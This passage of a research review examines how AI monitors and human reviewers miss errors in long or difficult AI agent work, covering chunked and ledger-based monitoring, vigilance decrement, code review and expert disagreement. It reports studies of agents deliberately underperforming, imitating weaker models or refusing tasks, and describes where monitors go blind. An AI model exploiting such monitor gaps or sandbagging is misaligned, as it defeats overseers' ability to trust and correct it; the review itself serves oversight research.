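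Detection got worse as problems spanned more of the conversation. The researchers rated it medium for a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language, both visible in a single turn. They rated it low for items that appeared in the cart without being ordered, very low for mistakes in handling the customer's confirmation, and close to zero when the agent lost track of which order the customer was confirming after several unrelated questions. These are verbal ratings, and there is no measured catch rate for each kind of problem.

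The monitor had flagged many of the problems that the check let through. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or the confirmation. But its scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The check didn't use these scores, and failed a conversation only when the agent stopped working or broke a fixed rule. The study is therefore weak evidence that monitors can't connect distant turns, but it does show that a team has to test every step between the monitor's note and the final decision.

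### Monitors that stay accurate

Some monitors handle longer records well. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked seven models to decide whether a service had leaked one customer's data to another. A single record can't show this, because a leaked address looks like any other address. Xu therefore also gave each monitor a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule to block the response if it differed between the two runs.

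As the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy and ended barely above chance. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern, and accuracy on short sessions didn't predict which models would fail. Without the second run, accuracy stayed at about 50% at every length because the record didn't contain the answer.

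Xu's sessions were synthetic, and 64 short turns are far shorter than 800,000 tokens. The rule also specified exactly what each monitor should compare, so the task was easier than searching for an unknown kind of misbehaviour. Even so, the models differed enough that a team should test its own monitor on records as long as those it will review.

### Reminders and chunks

The simplest remedy is to repeat the monitor's instructions. When Martin and Roger inserted a reminder after every tool call to look for harmful actions, monitors caught more of the conspicuous violations, but not more of the subtle ones that had 300,000 harmless tokens on either side. Training helped with an even narrower range of violations. GPT-4.1 got better at catching ones much like those in its training data, but not clearly better at catching the subtle ones.

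Running the monitor several times as the transcript grows worked better than running it once at the end, because at least one reading then comes soon after any harmful action. But the monitor has to process many more tokens if it starts from the beginning each time. For a run of 500 steps with 1,000 tokens each, one reading at the end covers 500,000 tokens, while a reading after every step covers about 125 million in total. Each extra reading also adds another chance of a false alarm.

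Chunking avoids the repeated reading by splitting the transcript into pieces and judging each one separately. A small experiment tested this on 553 transcripts from METR's MALT dataset, 293 of them harmless. In the other 260, the agent did worse than it could have, usually because its prompt had told it to. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, where the highest chunk score became the transcript's score.

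Chunking caught many of the cases that reading the whole transcript had missed: 93% of those where the agent deliberately solved only part of the problem, 86% where it imitated a weaker model, and 45% where it refused to do the work. It raised no false alarms on the harmless transcripts. Chunking doesn't help when the monitor can't recognise a behaviour even in a short extract. Neither method caught any of the 17 cases in which the agent gave up, or any of the 53 in which it reasoned about the task in unusual ways.

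Chunking also produces fewer verdicts than checking every step. If a 500-step run is split into 25 chunks of 20 steps, a false alarm rate of 0.5% per chunk would flag 12% of clean runs, while the same rate per step would flag 92%. But the rate per chunk may well be higher than the rate per step, because each chunk contains more material that could trigger a false alarm.

A monitor that reads a record in chunks can't catch an error if no single chunk contains the evidence for it. Several payments may each fall within a limit but together exceed it, or an agent may contradict a result from hundreds of steps earlier. Omissions are a particular problem. If a chunk doesn't show the agent checking whether a customer is eligible for a refund, the monitor can't tell whether the agent skipped the check or did it in an earlier chunk. Overlapping chunks help only when the relevant steps are close together.

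Copying the user's instructions into every chunk would let the monitor catch some of these errors. In the customer-service runs that Qi and colleagues annotated, 52% of decisive errors conflicted with the task instructions, while 46% conflicted with something earlier in the record. In the programming runs, the figures were 73% and 24%. Some of that earlier material will be in the same chunk as the error, but when it isn't, the monitor needs a way to carry facts from one chunk to the next.

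### Ledgers and explicit checks

Yang and colleagues tested a method in which one model reads the whole transcript and writes a ledger, a list of relevant facts such as who may receive money and which payments the agent made. This model doesn't judge anything. A second model then reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score. In records of more than 50,000 tokens, the method raised the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless runs from about zero to more than 1.5 points on the five-point scale for most kinds of violation.

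The first model still has to find the facts in a long text, and Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model in the test, gained little on the more complex violations. A neutral list can also leave out what made a pattern suspicious. The comparison favoured the ledger because its extraction prompts listed the facts relevant to each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. Some of the gain may come from knowing what to look for. A ledger also won't record facts it wasn't designed to capture, such as a deleted backup if it was designed for payments.

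TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues' method, condenses the record in a similar way. It keeps the current step in full, summarises the two before it, and reduces earlier steps to brief notes. It then checks whether the agent repaired each error and whether the error affected the outcome. On the programming runs, which averaged 120 steps, it found the decisive error 24% of the time, compared with 17% for the same model without it. Its accuracy stayed above 20% in the longest group of runs across all the test sets. The condensed history contributed most. When the researchers cut the record short instead, average accuracy on the customer-service and programming runs fell from 39% to 18%. But cutting the record short removes evidence, so almost any summary should do better.

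More explicit instructions can help even when the monitor reads the same record. Mohammadi showed a model every step of the support-desk runs. When asked only about the final reply, the model had an informedness of 0.69 on the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. When instructed to check each step, it caught all of these faults and flagged no clean runs, for an informedness of 1. The correct runs had only six steps, so the result doesn't show that the instruction would work as well on a long transcript. Even with this instruction, the model missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to the final reply. A smaller model with the same instruction flagged every clean run.

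Xu found that adding one rule had a similar effect. In some of the leaks, the service gave an answer of the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address. Monitors with a general prompt judged 59% of these cases correctly. Adding a rule to check whether the answer was the right kind of value raised this to 84%.

### Reports that link back to the record

A monitor's finding is easier to check if it cites the exact passages behind it. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that groups related requests, actions and results and labels each with its place in the record. The monitor reads this organised version and cites the labels. In the longest third of coding sessions, the share in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose from 42% to 53%, still well below the 67% that the same models achieved on the shortest sessions without the program. The method improved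 most scores across eight models, but a few stayed level or fell slightly.

Reviewers also need an overview of longer records. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that puts an agent's activities, its token use and the work of its sub-agents on one timeline. Language models label the activities, and each label links to the turns it describes. The researchers demonstrated the tool on an AI research project that generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work delegated to sub-agents. The timeline showed that the agents had spent most of their effort on operations and writing the paper, and had done little sustained work on developing hypotheses.

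This demonstration didn't measure how much more accurately people judge a run with the tool. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that a label isn't necessarily correct because several models agree on it, and that an expert usually has to judge whether it is. Links help a reviewer check the models' labels, but if the models failed to label an important episode, the reviewer would still have to find it among the 13 million tokens.

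## What human reviewers miss in long or large work

Unlike an AI monitor, a person who reads a long record gets tired and bored. Psychologists have studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for occasional events over a long period, since the 1940s. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported its rare jumps of two steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that Mackworth found performance clearly declined after the first half hour. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. The decline can also start sooner. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* summarises earlier work as finding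 that it occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15.

The clock test isolates the effect of time well, because a double jump looks the same in minute 50 as in minute 5 and nobody needs expertise to recognise one. But time alone doesn't always make people worse. In an experiment in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, participants responded to a stream of items but had to hold back when a particular one appeared. Their success rate at holding back fell from 59% in the first of four blocks to 50% in the last when the task was demanding, but stayed at about 65% throughout when it was undemanding.

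Memory load is one such demand. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman argued that people get worse at telling targets from non-targets only when events come quickly and each has to be compared with a remembered standard. Judging whether a tone is slightly louder than usual requires such a comparison, but picking out a tone from a burst of noise doesn't. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues tested this on 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. The average decline was 0.71 on their measure of effect size, where zero means no decline. Declines appeared in many kinds of task, including ones without a memory load.

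Memory load did matter in combination with pace. When people had to remember a sound or a brightness, the predicted decline rose from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest, but when they had to remember letters, numbers or other symbols, a faster pace slightly reduced the decline. Reading a transcript is closest to the symbol tasks, because the reader compares symbols with remembered instructions. The average declines in those tasks were nearly 0.8, but only eight of the 138 conditions were of this kind.

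### Less able to tell, or less willing to flag

A reviewer who catches fewer errors after an hour may have become worse at telling good work from bad, or may have become more inclined to call doubtful work fine. Signal detection theory separates the two. If *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the reviewer's sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The criterion is the reviewer's threshold for flagging, and a stricter one lowers both rates but leaves *d*′ unchanged. The values in this table are invented.

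| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| After an hour, less willing to flag | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 0.48 |
| After an hour, less able to tell | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.34 |

Suppose two tired reviewers each miss half the errors, one because they have become less willing to flag doubtful cases and the other because they have become worse at telling errors from correct work. Counting misses won't show which problem a reviewer has. The first reviewer could catch the missed errors by flagging more doubtful cases, but would also raise more false alarms. The second would raise far more false alarms to catch the same number of errors, and would probably benefit more from shorter sessions.

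Researchers still disagree about whether a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity is more common. In a 1977 review, John Swets concluded that people consistently adopt a stricter criterion as time passes. Sensitivity often didn't fall, and when it did fall significantly, the drop was about 20%. See and colleagues later found losses of sensitivity in most of their conditions. Thomson and colleagues replied that many of these losses may be artefacts. If a person raises almost no false alarms at the start, the false alarm rate can hardly fall, so a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity.

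They tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some easily confused ones, for creatures without four legs. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these confusable words alone, people had become less willing to respond but no less able to tell the two apart. Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact occurs but think it goes too far to conclude that people never lose sensitivity. They also discuss a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. A reviewer who scrolls past twenty files without reading them flags no real problems there and raises no false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from being both less willing to flag problems and less able to spot them.

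Feedback seems to reduce both the loss of sensitivity and the shift in criterion. In an 18-minute experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it, and the feedback group's criterion also shifted less. People who review real work seldom get such feedback. An error they missed may surface months later, if at all, and often someone else finds it.

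### Rare errors

In vigilance experiments the signal usually disappears after a moment, but reviewers can look at code and transcripts for as long as they want. Research on visual search is closer to that situation. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss many more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of them. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

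These experiments vary only how often targets appear, so the difference comes from rarity, not length or difficulty. But long tasks tend to make errors rare. In the renaming job, 2 of the 2,000 edits are bad, a prevalence of 0.1%. Breast cancer screening, a standard example in this research, has a prevalence of 0.3–0.4%, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

People miss rare targets partly because those who rarely find anything get quicker at deciding that nothing is there. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes the prevailing theory as a shift of criterion, after which people report only the most obvious or typical targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment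 in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

Whatever the cause, the effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. People caught more of the rare targets only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done. This also raised false alarms, as would be expected if people had become more willing to report a target.

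The same effect could offset some of the benefit of a more reliable agent. Suppose an agent improves so that 1 piece of work in 100 is flawed instead of 10, and its reviewer catches 60% of the flawed pieces instead of 80% because they have become rare. The share of work with an undetected flaw then falls fivefold, from 2 in 100 to 0.4 in 100, although the agent produces ten times fewer flawed pieces.

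### Large code changes

Code review gives the best evidence on large pieces of real work. On most software teams, a developer submits a bundle of edits to one or more files, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. The review tool marks the edited lines and usually lists the files alphabetically.

Many teams follow a rule of thumb that a reviewer should read no more than about 400 lines of code at a time, at less than 500 lines an hour. It comes from a study of roughly 2,500 reviews at Cisco, published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sells code review software. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when changes were large or when they read fast. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study couldn't measure what share of them reviewers caught. Large changes may have fewer defects per line to find, for example because much of the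 code was moved from elsewhere. Developers also chose the size of their changes and reviewers chose their speed, and a reviewer may read a change quickly because it is simple. The rule may well be sensible, but the study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

More recent data show that reviewers give each file less attention when a change is large. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 open projects. With each additional file, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%, which compounds to a drop of about 60% over ten extra files.

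It's less clear that reviewers miss more bugs in large changes. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a latent bug if a later bug fix involved it. The rate of latent bugs was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for both very small and very large ones. They suggest that a very small change may give the reviewer too little context. The measure is crude, since it counts more than half of all files as buggy and probably picks up a lot of routine maintenance. Large pull requests also differ from small ones in many ways besides length, so these results can't isolate the effect of length either.

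### The last file in the list

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, studied how a file's position affects its review, separately from its contents. In 219,476 pull requests from popular Java projects, later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines added and whether the file was a test. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed the same change to five short files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

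One bug was in a discount calculation. According to a comment in the code, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only above level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other bug was a missing command that made the program apply the wrong shipping cost. 52% of people found it when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance.

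Participants kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Although the entire change was at most about 300 lines, well within SmartBear's limit, 30 of the 106 participants found neither bug. The researchers had excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review, so ordinary reviewers may well do worse.

Complexity can't explain the result for the discount bug, because the bugs and the surrounding code were the same for everyone. Only the order of the files varied, and reviewers gave less attention to whatever came last, which is some reason to expect more misses in longer reviews. But everyone reviewed five files, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the catch rate falls as files are added. The researchers also didn't report false alarms, so the drop could come from reviewers getting worse at telling bugs from correct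 code, becoming less willing to flag possible bugs, or simply reading less.

After the researchers showed participants both bugs, 73% said the discount bug's position had made no difference to whether they found it, and 76% said the same of the other bug. But in an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, 64% were concerned that the default order might cause them to miss bugs.

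### Errors spread over several places

Reviewers can find some bugs only by connecting pieces of code that are far apart. Software researchers call these delocalised defects. For example, one file may store a price in cents while another, which looks correct on its own, reads it as euros. In a 2019 experiment by Tobias Baum and colleagues, which Fregnan and colleagues summarise, reviewers with greater working memory were better at finding these defects, but working memory made little difference for other kinds.

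This is mainly evidence about complexity. The reviewer has to remember one piece of code while reading another, which can be hard even in a short change. Length makes this harder when it puts more material between the two pieces, but not in the renaming job, where the reviewer can judge each edit and forget it. Large changes made of independent edits therefore mostly test a reviewer's attention, while large connected changes also test memory. A limit on the number of lines doesn't distinguish between them. Dividing a connected change among several reviewers has the same drawback as chunking a transcript, because the two halves of an error may go to different reviewers.

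### Is uneven reading a mistake?

A reviewer who skips much of a large change may be using limited time well. Suppose 3 of the 30 files in a pull request contain 80% of its errors. A reviewer who reads only those three and catches 80% of their errors catches 64% of all errors. A reviewer who spreads the same hours evenly and catches 40% of the errors in every file catches only 40% overall. Reviewers seem to choose where to look. In earlier research that Rahman and colleagues cite, 44.6% of reviewers did not follow alphabetical order, often starting with the largest edits, the tests, or the files mentioned in the description.

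Reviewers' sensible choice of which files to focus on could also explain a discouraging finding by Rahman and colleagues, that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. If reviewers comment most on the riskiest files, those files may still have more bugs than the rest, even after a good review.

But selection can't explain the result of Fregnan and colleagues' experiment. The two files were almost the same length, each contained one bug, and the researchers randomized their order, so participants had no good reason to spend more time on the first one. Selection also depends on knowing where errors tend to be. Experienced reviewers have learned this largely from human colleagues, who are more likely to make mistakes in complicated code than in a routine edit. An AI agent may make mistakes in different places, in which case reviewers would be checking the wrong files.

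Code review has purposes besides finding bugs. Studies at Microsoft and Google found that it also spreads knowledge of the code through the team. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which 75% of the defects that reviewers found would make the code harder to change later but didn't affect how it currently worked. Automated tests are often better than reviewers at finding code that gives wrong results. A team with good tests may therefore get plenty of value from reviewers who miss most functional bugs. That value does little to help a team that relies on its reviewers to stop an agent from introducing a security hole, particularly one that no test covers.

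### When AI agents write the code

AI agents have suddenly increased the supply of code, so researchers can now observe the effects. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, reviews, calendar entries and the completion of planned tasks. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November version, which covers 445 million events at 655 firms up to August 2026.

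Chen and Stratton estimate the effects of AI tools by using differences in when firms adopted them. They compare how work changed at firms that had adopted the tools with how it changed over the same period at firms that hadn't yet, or never did. This method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, assumes that work in the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools. They argue that much of the difference in timing comes from security checks, legal approval and trial runs, which take longer at some firms for reasons that have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if, say, firms tended to adopt agents just as they began an ambitious new product.

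| Change after a firm adopts AI coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Planned tasks completed | No significant change; at most +12% | +14%, borderline significant |

The newer estimate for completed tasks is slightly above the upper bound in the August version, so the exact figure depends on the firms and the period. In both versions, finished work grew much less than the amount of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap at a later stage. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use didn't rise. They too attribute the gap to the human steps in production.

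Much of the extra code was waiting for review. In the November version, pull requests took 56% longer to go from submission to approval. They waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review took 59% longer. Reviewers also left 39% more comments on each change.

Volume alone does not explain the delay, because a larger share of pull requests also needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the research, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed the same. This suggests that the drafts had become worse, and in Chen and Stratton's model, AI also lowers their quality. Volume still accounts for a good part of reviewers' extra work. With 36% more pull requests and 39% more comments on each, reviewers would be writing almost 90% more comments in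 total, and the two increases contribute about equally.

Reviewers may request more changes because the drafts contain more errors or because the reviewers flag code more readily, which signal detection theory calls a looser criterion. Some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, according to the same summary, and reviewers may be more suspicious of code they know an AI wrote. The firms' records don't show which requests were justified, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

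The results also don't isolate length, because the number of pull requests grew while each stayed about the same size. Both time and expertise limited how much reviewers could do, since someone already familiar with the code did 83% of reviews. At one firm, the only person allowed to approve changes to a project was a senior engineer, who looked at a junior colleague's work about once a week. Hiring more people wouldn't quickly shorten the wait for reviews like these.

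Chen and Stratton estimate that firms moved labour from writing code to reviewing it, with 23% less spent on writing and 43% more on reviewing. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had written that in most teams, overloaded reviewers start approving code without reading it, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay to track their engineering work may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages.

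Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in open projects before and after AI agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend.

AI reviewers have done little to shorten the queue. In Chen and Stratton's November data, 79% of firms had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. They reported that AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had just as much difficulty keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't. The busiest developers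 may be the most likely to use such tools, which would hide some of the benefit. Still, as with the position of a file, reviewers' own impressions are a weak guide to how well a review went.

Firms have a strong incentive to review code faster. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output grows by 58% over the five years to 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff points out that a firm can speed up review by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by letting more code through with less scrutiny, and that the time to approval falls either way.

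## What reviewers miss in short but difficult work

Reviewers can read a single page several times, so few of the errors they miss come from tiredness or skimming. Suppose a one-page memo recommends a higher dose of a heart drug. The doctor reviewing it may not know that the drug interacts with a common antibiotic. A better-informed doctor may still not notice that the memo compares patients who stayed on the drug with patients who quit, which is weak evidence about the dose. And two doctors who understand every line may disagree about whether two fewer strokes are worth ten more fainting fits. The first doctor could look up the interaction in a textbook, but the last two couldn't settle their disagreement that way.

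Work can be easy to judge even without an agreed standard. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, point out that people can easily tell whether a picture shows a bus, although it is hard to specify what makes something a bus. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise only when human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

### Missing knowledge

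David Rein and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of missing knowledge with *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists. Other specialists in the same field answered the questions, as did skilled non-experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in a different field. The non-experts could search the web but not use AI assistants, and they spent an average of 37 minutes per question. They got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight.

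Both groups read the same short questions, so length can't explain the gap. We can translate it into reviewing terms by imagining a reviewer who answers each question and flags the AI system's answer whenever the two differ. If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, and wrong answers fall evenly and independently on the three wrong options, then

$$\text{catch rate} = 1-\frac{1-q}{3}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = 1-q, \qquad \text{informedness} = \frac{4q-1}{3}$$

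A non-expert with GPQA's average accuracy would have an informedness of 0.12, and a specialist 0.53.

Even the specialist would struggle to review a current model's answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, before counting its refusals as failures. A model that accurate gets 7 of every 100 answers wrong. The specialist would flag about 6 of the wrong answers and 33 of the correct ones, while the non-expert would flag 5 or 6 of the wrong answers and 61 of the correct ones.

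This is a crude way to review, since most reviewers see the reasoning as well as the answer. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. His example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* is a bug in a program, which is much easier to confirm once someone has pointed to the faulty line. A worked answer might help GPQA's non-experts in the same way by showing them which facts to look up. It could also mislead them, because a wrong answer can come with an explanation whose flaws only a specialist would notice.

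The available experts may not be specialised enough to review research-level work. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one within about a day, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Paying a physicist to check an answer by solving the problem again would cost far more than generating the answer did.

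### Wrong answers in an exam for experts

Experts can also approve wrong answers in their own field if they have too little time. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, and developers score their models against its official answers. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, audited the benchmark's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology, using an AI agent called Crow and independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers to these questions and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

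One question in the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. Calculations suggest it would be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive. A chemist could find this out in a short search. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the benchmark's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

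The organisers made this worse by accepting only questions that leading AI models got wrong, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong whenever the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5 in every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80% of the other 95. Removing the solved questions leaves 19 sound questions and the 5 faulty ones, so the share with a wrong official answer rises from 5% to 21%.

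The benchmark's makers later ran their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. The two figures measure different things, since an expert may defend an answer that some published paper contradicts. But even the lower figure is high for a test that developers use to compare models whose scores differ by a few percentage points.

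### Flaws that knowledgeable reviewers miss

A reviewer who knows the relevant facts may still not follow the argument. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a puzzle about a game show in which a car is hidden behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different one with a goat behind it. Vos Savant correctly said that a contestant who switches to the remaining door wins two times in three. About 10,000 readers wrote in, including nearly 1,000 with PhDs, and most said she was wrong. The explanation takes a paragraph and uses only elementary probability. According to Andrew Vázsonyi, a friend of the mathematician Paul Erdős, even Erdős rejected the answer until he saw a computer simulation of the game.

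People who disagree with a column are the most likely to write in, so we can't tell from the letters how common the mistake was. In peer review, researchers can measure how often reviewers miss flaws by planting some in a paper and counting how many are reported. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted by the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' identities from reviewers made no significant difference, and neither did asking reviewers to sign their reports.

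Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger experiment with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. After the first paper, some attended a training workshop or worked through a training package, but the training had only a small effect.

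Reviewers caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments more often than any other error. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject them. Many of the reviewers who missed it must have known that it mattered, because any textbook on clinical trials warns against it. They may not have recognised it in the description of the method, or may have read that part too quickly.

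A catch rate of about 30% per error probably understates how many errors the reviewers noticed. Someone who finds one fatal flaw has enough reason to reject a paper and may not bother to list the other eight. That does little harm if the only decision is whether to publish. It matters more when an AI developer uses the review to repair the work, because the unlisted errors remain uncorrected.

Neither experiment measured a false alarm rate, so we can't calculate the reviewers' informedness. Leike proposes showing each reviewer either the original work or a copy with a planted flaw, which would make this possible. People at the talk objected that a reviewer might learn to recognise signs that someone has altered the text without understanding what is wrong with it. Leike also acknowledged that flaws planted by people may be easier to find than the ones AI systems produce on their own.

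### When experts apply different standards

Matthew Inglis and colleagues (2013) found that 109 research-active mathematicians disagreed about whether a short proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, even though mathematics has clearer standards than most fields. The proof starts from the usual rule for integrating a power of *x*, which breaks down for 1/*x*, and takes a limit to reach the correct answer for 1/*x*. It doesn't justify exchanging the limit and the integral. About 27% judged the proof valid and 73% invalid.

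The theorem is true, and a mathematician could fill the gap, so the disagreement was largely about how much a proof may leave out. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who accepted it usually didn't change their minds when the researchers showed them an objection other mathematicians raised. Pointing out a flaw therefore helps much less when the reviewer doesn't consider it a flaw. A formal proof that a computer can check would settle whether every step follows, but not how much detail an ordinary proof needs.

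Research proposals don't end in a theorem that reviewers can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined how well experts and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

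When the researchers worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Discussion didn't raise this overall, but when a researcher was strongly confident, agreement with people outside the discussion rose from 59% to 68%. The final benchmark includes only pairs that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, and other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of them. That estimate often combines scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

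So the 77% applies to relatively clear cases, and experts given two ordinary proposals from this set would agree much less often. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. The last column of the table lists what might resolve each kind.

| Reason for disagreement | Share | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations of how a technique or future AI system will behave | 23% | Running the experiment, where that is possible |
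| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Agreeing on priorities |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other reasons | 19% | |

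Misreading and missing knowledge together account for about a quarter of the disagreements. A larger share comes from differences in predictions and priorities, which two reviewers can still have when both are careful and well informed.

### AI models as judges of research

The AI models did worse than the researchers on TASTE. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert label on 60% of the pairs of proposals. All the others scored within the range that guessing could produce, about 10 percentage points either side of 50% for a test this small. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

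Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the merits of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies it was wrong on most of those 18.

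Other AI judges have been too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4% of the proposals experts considered unsound and wrongly flagged none of the sound ones, for an informedness of 0.05. A more aggressive prompt raised the catch rate to 56% and the false alarm rate to 26%. Informedness rose to 0.30, so the model could recognise some weaknesses it had let pass under the standard prompt.

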